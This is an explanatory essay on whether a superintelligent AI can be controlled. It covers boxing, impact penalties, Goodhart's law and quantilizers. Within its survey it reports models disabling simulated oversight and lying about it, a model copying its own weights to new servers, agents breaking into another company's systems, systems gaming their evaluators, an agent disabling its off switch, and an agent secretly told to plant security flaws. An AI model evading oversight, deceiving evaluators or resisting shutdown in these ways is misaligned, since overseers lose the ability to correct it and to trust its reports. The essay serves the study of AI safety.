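# Can a superintelligent system be kept under control? Limits on its actions, and the problem of unknown unknowns

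## What does it mean to keep a superintelligent system under control?

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field of thought. Nobody has built one. The control problem is how to build and use such a system without it causing people serious or irreversible harm. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this worry in the early decades of computing, and it has since reached regulators. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. One approach is to limit what the system may do, what it may use and how far it may improve itself. People disagree about whether such limits could hold against a system more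 intelligent than the people who set them. The limits might also fail in ways that nobody has yet thought of.

The definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 1997 wording TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in an encyclopaedia entry. Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that only excels at chess does not qualify. Social skills matter for control because a system could get past a limit by persuading its operator to lift it. Speed also matters for control. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who reviewed Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, gives the example of a machine that works out general relativity in an hour, where Einstein took a decade. At that rate, a system left unattended for eight hours overnight would do about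 eighty years of Einstein's work.

### From Good's proviso to the systems of 2026

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the classic statement of the problem. Good, a British mathematician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", through a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

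Writers who quote the passage usually omit that condition, as the technology site Gizmodo has noted, and also omit Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good did not oppose building the machine. His condition is awkward, though, because it leaves the machine to solve the control problem, and the machine's answer is useful only if people already control it well enough to get an honest and complete one.

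For half a century, this had little practical importance. As late as 2015, Daniel Dewey estimated that AI research was at least a few decades away from systems that far exceed human abilities in most domains, in an essay excerpted in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015).

The distance looks shorter now. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, reported that AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools) could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more. That figure is the length of task the model completes half the time, a laxer standard than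 "reliably", and METR regards its measurements above sixteen hours as untrustworthy. Even so, the change is large. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation of August 2026.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system to have the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They found early signs of the ability, but nothing near the necessary level. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. One model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that hold what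 a model has learned) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, and they lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. The finding about long tasks has become outdated fastest, and the February judgement that models were far from the necessary level relied on it.

Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. Experiments have not settled the question. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial settings, and perhaps no responsible researcher would run a realistic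 test of the most dangerous properties.

### Predicting, correcting, limiting

Much of the argument about control depends on what the word means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain, with some justification, that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom define it. The word has at least three meanings. It can mean predicting a system, or knowing beforehand what it will do. It can mean correcting a system, which requires people to notice a bad action and change or stop the system in time. It can also mean keeping a system within fixed limits, so that people can count on certain things not happening even though they may be unable to predict or correct it.

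Predictability and control do not always go together in ordinary machines. A ballistic missile is highly predictable after launch, but nobody can call it back. A strong chess program's moves are hard to predict, since an opponent who could predict each one would play as well as the program does. Yet anyone can switch it off and say with confidence that it will not move a rook diagonally.

The chess program is relevant to an argument that Uuk and colleagues take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes four ways for a system to take commands. A system under explicit control follows orders literally, which is unsafe and occasionally impossible, since no system can consistently obey the order "Disobey me". Under implicit control, it interprets orders using common sense. Under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control, it models what the speaker probably wants.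 Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. A system with more room to interpret makes fewer mistakes from taking commands too literally, but its actions are harder to predict. Uuk and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully control a system with some autonomy, because they cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict.

The claim that we can't predict what a superintelligent system will do seems right for single actions, but it doesn't follow that we can't know the limits on those actions. A chess player may not know an opponent's next move and still be certain how a rook can move. Since a superintelligence would by definition be hard to predict step by step, controlling it has to depend on correcting its errors and limiting its actions. Correction works only if somebody notices an error while it can still be reversed.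 If the harm would come too quickly for that, or could not be undone, control has to depend on limits alone.

Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a farmer who cannot cook lacks control because he stays hungry even after a great harvest. People can likewise lose control of what they care about through AI far less capable than a superintelligence, even if no system seizes it. They might also keep control without directly commanding the AI. This is a fair point, since a system could respect every limit on its actions and still leave people dependent on it for their food supply. But if those limits failed against a superintelligence, this broader control would be in danger too, so the limits are worth examining on their own.

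### Bostrom's two families of method

Bostrom's 2014 book supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book's ninth chapter, a developer who wants an AI system to carry out the developer's wishes faces what economists call a principal-agent problem, as an employer does with an employee. Watching the system's behaviour will not solve the problem, because a system with bad goals may have good reason to behave well while it is weak. The two remaining options are capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do, whatever it wants. Motivation selection, as the encyclopaedia entry *Motivation selection method* defines it, shapes what the system wants to do. Bostrom lists several methods of each.

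| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
| Boxing | Cut contact with the outside world to a minimum | A computer with no network connection that exchanges text with one operator |
| Incentives | Arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays | Reward tokens that the system cannot forge |
| Stunting | Hold down the system's abilities or its information | A system with no data about its own hardware |
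| Tripwires | Test in secret and shut down at a warning sign | A planted opportunity to misbehave, as bait |
| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Write the desired rules or goals into the system | Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics |
| Domesticity | Give it goals that reach over a narrow range of things | A machine that aims only to answer the question before it |
| Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what to value | An instruction to do what people would want if they knew more |
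| Augmentation | Start from a mind with decent motives and make it more intelligent | Enhancement of a human brain |

Each method has a drawback. A box needs an opening, because one that lets nothing out is useless. A stunted system must be weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be worth running, and a capable one may infer a great deal from very little information. Direct specification requires people to work out what they want and code it precisely, and *Superintelligence 14*, the companion guide, expresses doubt that they can do either. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Koch asks whether a superintelligence under that law should close polluting industries if doing so would cause a decade-long worldwide depression.

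Capability control also has a strategic weakness. *Superintelligence 13* says that it mostly delays the problem, because while one developer keeps a system boxed, a less careful developer may release another. The guide allows that this may be too gloomy, since a constrained system might still do useful work or help make the world more stable. It also reports that the reviewer Brian Clegg and the writer Kevin Kelly see no great difficulty in controlling an AI. They argue that if it misbehaves, engineers can reprogram it or, as a last resort, shut down the power station that supplies it. Their argument assumes that somebody notices in time and that the system does not interfere.

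The families are less cleanly separated than they appear in the table. For example, a rule against spending money can be enforced from outside the system, by a bank that refuses the payment, or built into the system as a goal of not spending.

### What a limit has to withstand

Limits on a system's actions determine which steps it may take. For example, it may be allowed to draft a payment but not to send it. Limits on resources cover computing power, money, data and connections to other machines. Dewey's essay explains why these need separate treatment. More resources help with many tasks, so even a system with a harmless task has a reason to acquire them, and this may cause large side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task did not require. Limits on self-directed optimisation restrict how hard a system searches for better ways to reach its goal and how far it may improve itself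 or build successors. Without them, a system that its other limits safely contain may become too capable for those limits within a month.

A system's boundary of action is the line between what it may do and what it may not. The boundary its makers wrote down can differ from the one that software, hardware and staff enforce. Bengio and colleagues draw a related distinction between permissions, which are what a system is authorised to do, and access, which covers the channels through which it can affect the world.

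To be reliable, such a boundary has to hold in situations that its designers never tried. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different rule from the intended one, and nobody could have told the two apart during training. A system can learn a prohibition wrongly in the same way.

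The boundary also has to hold when a system searches hard for the best plan. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets through a gap in the rules. A system that picks plans at random will rarely choose it, but one that compares all thousand will choose it every time if it best serves the system's goal. Developers usually have to give a system a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want, and proxies have gaps of this kind. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems exploit such gaps more often.

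A limit also has to hold across a very large number of decisions. If it fails with probability *p* at each decision, and the decisions are independent, it survives *n* decisions with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A limit that fails once in a million times has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million decisions and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. At that failure rate, one request a week from each would produce about 700 failures a week. Most chatbot failures do little harm, but if one failure could be irreversible, a 99 per cent chance of getting through a billion decisions requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion. The formula also understates the risk in one respect, because a system that searches for gaps does not run into them at random.

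### Known and unknown unknowns

Calculations like these work only for failures that somebody has already identified. An engineer designing a footbridge does not know how strong the wind will get over the next hundred years, so she consults the weather records and adds a safety margin. The maximum wind speed is a known unknown, something that people know to ask about but cannot yet answer.

The designers of London's Millennium Bridge had allowed for wind and for the weight of a crowd. When the bridge opened in June 2000 it began to sway sideways, the walkers adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and their steps made the swaying worse. The operators closed it two days later. For the design team this was an unknown unknown, a way of failing that appeared on no list and in no test. (A few engineers had described the effect on other bridges, so the ignorance was local. With a superintelligence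 there would be no other bridges to consult.)

Bengio and colleagues use the same term for AI. They write that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and that it is hard to predict whether existing ones will protect against dangers nobody is yet considering. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed.

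## Can the permitted actions be written down completely?

The simplest way to limit a system's actions is to list what it must not do. Laws and school rules take this form, and they work fairly well on people, most of whom don't search for the most profitable act that no rule prohibits. A system that searches for the best available plan will routinely find such acts.

### Lists of forbidden actions

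Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page from a website where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, describes an imaginary AI whose programmers have given it the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. Then the programmers add computing power, and the AI begins to consider plans it could not consider before. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI scores telling a joke at 10 points, giving someone heroin at 90, cocaine at 89, and a newly invented drug at 88.

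In the first round, the programmers catch the AI planning to hand out heroin and subtract 100 points from any plan that includes it, which lowers heroin's score to −10. Once the AI has improved enough to think of cocaine, it plans to hand that out instead. In the second round, the programmers penalise every drug on the official schedule of prohibited substances, and the AI plans research into a drug that isn't on any schedule. In the third, they extend the penalty to the forcible administration of any psychoactive drug by the AI, and it plans to pay people to administer the drugs.

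Three rounds of repair have lowered the AI's score by a few points out of 90. After each repair the system behaves well for a while because it has not yet found the next plan, so the programmers have some reason to believe they have fixed the problem. In Arbital's version, the repairs continue until the AI is capable enough to stop anyone from editing it. It then finds a way to make human brains produce large amounts of their own opiates without administering any drug.

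Each penalty rules out one plan but doesn't change what made that plan score well. Similar plans share most of its features and therefore most of its score, so the best remaining plan tends to be a close variant that the rule doesn't cover, known as the "nearest unblocked strategy". This problem depends on the system choosing the top-scoring plan, or something close to it. A quantilizer, which picks at random from among the better plans, would be less prone to it.

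A related problem explains why the top-scoring plan is so often strange. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky recalls Bill Hibbard's early proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system with this goal would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. More faces fit if each one is smaller, so maximising the number of smiles also minimises their size. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme. Yudkowsky treats this as a special case of what he calls an unforeseen maximum, where the highest-scoring option is one the designers never considered.

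Limits on quantities can fail in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because it gets a higher score for more water. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent stays within this limit while building other agents, which build more agents and flood the workplace again.

A list of forbidden actions can be complete when there are few options. In noughts and crosses, someone who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is the centre under another name. The real world has far too many options for such a check, and human categories are more complicated than they look. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has no simple chemical description, and "harmful" is a much broader category. Arbital also gives the example of businesses, which often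 respond when a government outlaws a profitable practice by switching to a similar one that barely satisfies the letter of the law.

A commenter whom the page's author addresses as Paul accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. He says that any design that maximises an explicit goal minus a set of penalties is obviously unworkable, and that reasonable developers will build something else. This criticism of the happiness story is fair, because few people today would write an AI's goals by hand. But the story's lesson still applies to a system that learned its goal, if some part of it searches hard for whatever scores well. The systems that human feedback made more convincing but no more accurate had no list of penalties to get around, yet they still found a way to score well without doing what people wanted.

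### Lists of permitted actions

Arbital recommends listing the actions that the system may take and forbidding everything else. A chess program, for example, never moves a rook diagonally because it can make only the moves that the rules allow for each piece.

The main advantage of listing permitted actions instead of forbidden ones is that omissions are less dangerous. If a dangerous action is left off a list of forbidden actions, nobody may notice until the system takes it. When a useful action is missing from a list of permitted ones, the system can't do it, and a user complains. A list of permitted actions therefore gives some protection against actions that nobody imagined, assuming that a sandbox or some other mechanism enforces it.

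A list of permitted actions gives much less protection against unimagined consequences of the actions on it than against actions left off it. A chess move affects only the board, but the effects of most useful actions depend on their content and on how people respond. For example, the single entry "send a message" covers both a dinner invitation and an order to launch missiles.

The extreme case is an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Its list of permitted actions is complete with one entry. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom nevertheless concluded that an oracle would remain potentially dangerous, though perhaps safer than an unrestricted AI.

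Suppose doctors ask an oracle for a drug against some cancer and it returns the structure of a molecule. Chemists make the molecule and hospitals give it to patients, so the oracle has had a large physical effect without breaking its rule. If the molecule also does something else, the doctors may find out only years later. They could refuse to use any answer they do not fully understand, but that would remove most of the reason for consulting a superintelligence. The oracle could also use an answer to persuade its operators to connect it to the internet.

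*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a way to limit the answers an AI can give. An investor lists a thousand shares, and the AI names one of them. If the AI is off, a random device names one instead. The best share therefore had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked anyway, and the AI can only raise that chance. A choice among a thousand items carries only about ten bits of information, which leaves little room for a hidden blueprint or a persuasive speech. But someone has to write down every possible answer beforehand, so the method can't be used to find a cure that nobody has discovered.

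### Penalising large effects

If no list of actions can exclude every harmful effect, designers might instead discourage large effects of any kind, without having to specify in advance which ones are bad. The harm in the happiness story and in the flooded workplace came with enormous side effects, so an AI that avoided side effects would be safer even with a badly chosen goal.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall goal as *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how much impact matters. They cap *u* but not *R*, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an unlimited impact.

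Defining *R* is the hard part, because everything an AI does changes the world in some way, if only by moving air molecules. Armstrong and Levinstein compare forecasts for a world where the AI has been switched on and a world where it never was. To separate important changes from trivial ones, they would describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that a system could not take over the world without changing at least some of these facts.

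Setting *μ* is also difficult. An operator could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that even after a million cautious steps, the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour, because there may be no safe range in between. If people can tell that the AI has acted at all, that knowledge alone might influence economic policy or later AI research, and then every useful action would count as high impact.

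### Keeping other goals within reach

Later researchers made the idea concrete enough to test on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin by comparing an agent that has to cross a room, and could break a vase on the way, with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs, so the second agent could not make the omelette. A penalty can be large enough to make the first agent go around the vase but small enough to let the second one cook.

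Their penalty, relative reachability, looks at every state that the world could be in and asks how easily the agent could still bring it about. It compares this with a baseline, a state of the world that stands for no interference, and averages the losses over all states:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*<sub>baseline</sub>(*s*) − *R*<sub>now</sub>(*s*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*s*) is the reachability of state *s*, which runs from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it incurs a larger penalty. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline would be the same in both cases.

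Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its real task. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. The reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* becomes:

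*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the reward for the task. *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking the action, and *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the second sum turns the total change into a proportion, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

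Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing a room directly, through a vase, and 0.9 for taking the slower route around it. Each route counts as a single action, and *λ* is 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default. The other numbers are invented.

| | Do nothing | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable score for arranging flowers in the vase | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attainable score for keeping the floor clean | 5 | 3 | 5 |
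| Attainable score for reaching the door | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total change compared with doing nothing | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Penalty (change ÷ 20 × 0.67) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Reward after penalty** | **0** | **0.77** | **0.87** |

The robot goes around the vase. It would break the vase if *λ* were below one third, so the result depends on the value of *λ*, which somebody has to choose.

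The auxiliary goals don't have to be ones the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of their tests. They argue that this works because being able to reach one goal usually goes along with being able to reach others. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, including any the designers forgot to mention. The method's most attractive feature is that it offers some protection for things nobody listed.

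They tested it in five gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves from square to square. The side effects were getting a crate stuck in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling the agent's own off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Agents with no penalty avoided the side effect in two games, and agents with relative reachability avoided it in three. Attainable utility preservation succeeded in all five when the agent had a perfect model of its world, and in four when it had to learn by trial and error. Turner has since tested the method in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, where it again avoided many side effects.

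### What counts as doing nothing

These measures all depend on the baseline, and the obvious choices go wrong. One obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a miniature sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent had to reach a goal square, which it could do without touching the dish. But a customer eating sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, they scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

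Another possible baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it gives the agent a reason to undo its good work. In a second game, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase kept counting as a change from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this game. By the same logic, an AI that cured a patient of a fatal disease would reduce its measured impact if the patient then died.

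In both games, the agent behaved worse with the safety measure than without it. To fix this, Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, an approach Krakovna and colleagues adapted. The agent is then penalised once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty. The penalty can also miss delayed effects. In the off-switch game, an agent could disable the switch one step before it would have been shut down. Turner and colleagues calculate that, if the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down gives 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount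 applied to later rewards. This is 250 at their setting of *γ* = 0.996. An agent can correct for this by predicting what would follow from each choice, but then the limit is only as good as its predictions.

A third difficulty is that small steps add up. In attainable utility preservation, the agent acts whenever the reward is higher than the penalty. For example, a robot might get a reward of 0.02 for each tree it fells, while each felling removes 1 per cent of its remaining ability to reach other goals. At *λ* = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.007, so it fells the tree. After 300 trees it has about 5 per cent of that ability left, and the penalty has never exceeded the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein's ceiling on the task score would help, because further trees would eventually earn no reward.

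The ceiling does not help when different systems take the steps. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and one of their schemes relies on this. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off and the laser misses, so each counts its own impact as low, but together they deflect the asteroid. The same arrangement could presumably produce a harmful result that nobody planned. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's outputs, but describe this as a patch. They add that patching stops "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", and a design can still be unsafe for reasons nobody has thought of.

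### Impact measures since the gridworlds

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is infeasible for anything much larger than a gridworld. Impact in general also remains hard to define. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) called a formal definition "elusive".

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language models. It keeps the penalty's structure but replaces the auxiliary goals with weaker AI models, each of which scores a proposed action and a safe default action. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. Its weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target that the user sets.

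They tested this on 300 software repairs. An agent wrote three versions of each repair, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Always using the most thorough version solved 29 per cent of the problems but let through a flaw in 55 per cent of cases, while always using the most basic version solved 12 per cent and let through none. With a target flaw rate of 5 per cent, the method met the target and solved 14.3 per cent. The weaker models restrained a stronger one, but at that setting the method solved only 2.3 percentage points more than always using the most basic version, compared with 17 points more for always using the most thorough.

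Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and that it needs a default action known to be safe. The first limitation matters more for a superintelligence. The weight rises only after somebody notices that harm has occurred, so the method cannot learn from a harm that leaves nobody able to correct it.

### Davis's case for rough limits

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks theorists have made the whole problem look harder than it is. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, he proposes a one-sentence rule. The designers choose a group of admirable people who have died and tell the AI, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The AI can learn about them from their biographies. They have to be dead so that it cannot manipulate their opinions.

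Davis offers this as a minimum standard that would keep an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, and does not claim it would settle everyday moral questions. He concedes that it requires an AI with a very powerful understanding, but notes that Bostrom's own solutions do too. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be a master of social manipulation, and Davis replies that such a system would need to know what people consider moral. He finds it hard to see why it would be technically difficult to get a system that understands human morality to follow it. He would also keep dangerous equipment, such as the power grid and nuclear weapons, under the control of conventional programs whose behaviour people understand well.

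*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that a system can understand morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also raises a problem of timing. If programmers install the rule before the AI is capable, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves. If they wait and ask a capable AI to interpret the rule, they need a reason to trust its interpretation beforehand. Good's machine that tells people how to control it has the same problem.

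Davis was closer to the truth about understanding. Programmers no longer have to define "Gandhi" in code, because language models can apply a rule written in ordinary English. MIRI has the better argument about whether understanding leads to obedience, and a second experiment by Overman and Bayati illustrates it. They had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate the possible moves in a text adventure for usefulness and, in separate requests, identify ethical violations. When the usefulness ratings alone determined the moves, the violation rate in one game was 21.5 per cent. The model could recognise the violations, but this had no effect on play until the researchers also used its ethical judgments to choose moves.

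Davis's rule has a further weakness when the system it governs is searching hard for ways to achieve some other goal. In practice, the rule forbids whatever the AI predicts a group of dead people would have disapproved of. Those predictions will be much less reliable for acts that nobody in their lifetimes had imagined than for acts like murder and theft, which they knew and wrote about. A superintelligence's best plans are likely to include many acts that those people never imagined.

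## Can a system be built to pursue its goal less hard?

A system constrained by rules and penalties still searches as hard as it can among the plans that remain. Another approach is to weaken the search. A system that considers only fairly ordinary plans, or looks only one step ahead, should find fewer of the gaps in its instructions, even if its makers do not know where those gaps are.

### Why the highest score misleads

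Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A language model has three possible answers to a question. A proxy score weights an answer's true quality at 0.6 and an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, at 0.4.

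| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Proxy score** | **0.62** | **0.48** | **0.64** |

A system that picks the highest-scoring answer will give C every time, even though C is the worst of the three. Checking the proxy on the model's usual answers won't reveal this problem, because those are A and B, and A is both better and higher-scoring.

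Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the problem more generally. They write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is a plan's true value and *X* is the error, and keep only the plans whose *U* exceeds a threshold. How the average *V* of these plans changes as the threshold rises depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

Human height has thin tails, which means that extreme values are very rare. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has heavy tails, so if two strangers have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one of them probably owns almost all of it. (Formally, a distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.)

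Suppose that true value, *V*, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a plan has a proxy score of 10. The score could be half true value and half error (*V* and the error, *X*, are both 5), or it could be all error (*V* is 0 and *X* is 10). If the error follows the same bell curve, the even split is about 70 billion times more likely, so the plan is probably very good. If large errors instead become rare much more slowly, so that an error of 10 is one-sixteenth as likely as an error of 5, the all-error explanation is about 17,000 times more likely, and the plan is probably no better than average.

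Kwa and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. If the error has sufficiently thin tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans rises indefinitely with the threshold. If the error has heavy tails and true value has much thinner ones, that average eventually returns to the average for all plans, so selecting harder achieves nothing. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem implies only an average result, not a disaster. The outcome is worse if plans with extreme errors also tend to have low true value, as answer C does.

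Developers of language models already limit how hard a model pursues its goal. They train it to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and subtract a penalty when its behaviour drifts from what it was before this training. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous, undeserved score. This would greatly raise its average score and incur almost no penalty. Capping the score would prevent this, but a stock-trading system with a capped score would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

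The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have thin tails, with one ambiguous result. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and one of the models to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. They also searched separately for high-scoring strings and found nothing extreme. This is only mildly reassuring, because the favourable theorem also assumes that the error is independent of true value. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality declined when they optimised too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the independence assumption fails.

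### Stopping at "good enough"

A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any plan that meets a fixed standard instead of looking for the best one. If 90 per cent full were enough, Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent would gain nothing by flooding the workplace. But flooding it would also meet the standard, so the agent would have no reason to choose a safer plan instead.

A modest goal can also require extreme measures. If the agent must ensure a 99.99 per cent chance that the cauldron stays full until morning, it may have to lock out anyone who could empty it. An agent built to make only a fixed number of paperclips still has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it finishes.

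The agent could choose at random among the acceptable plans, which is how Kwa and colleagues suggest modelling a satisficer. If the error is heavy-tailed and the standard is high, it would do no better than average. A low standard would avoid that problem, but a plan chosen at random from every conceivable plan could be almost anything. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an attempt to build agents without an objective function. Most other proposals keep the objective and restrict the plans the agent can choose from.

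### Quantilizers

The best-known proposal of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

To build a quantilizer, designers choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour. For the trading system, this might be how often competent human traders make each kind of trade. The system ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring fraction *q*, measured by probability. It then picks one of these at random, with common actions more likely than rare ones. At *q* = 1 it imitates the traders, at *q* = 0.01 it picks from their highest-scoring 1 per cent, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

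Taylor's guarantee follows from the arithmetic. The actions that remain have a total base probability of *q*, so the system has to divide each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action *a* can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If *c*(*a*) is the harm an action does, which is zero or more, then:

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

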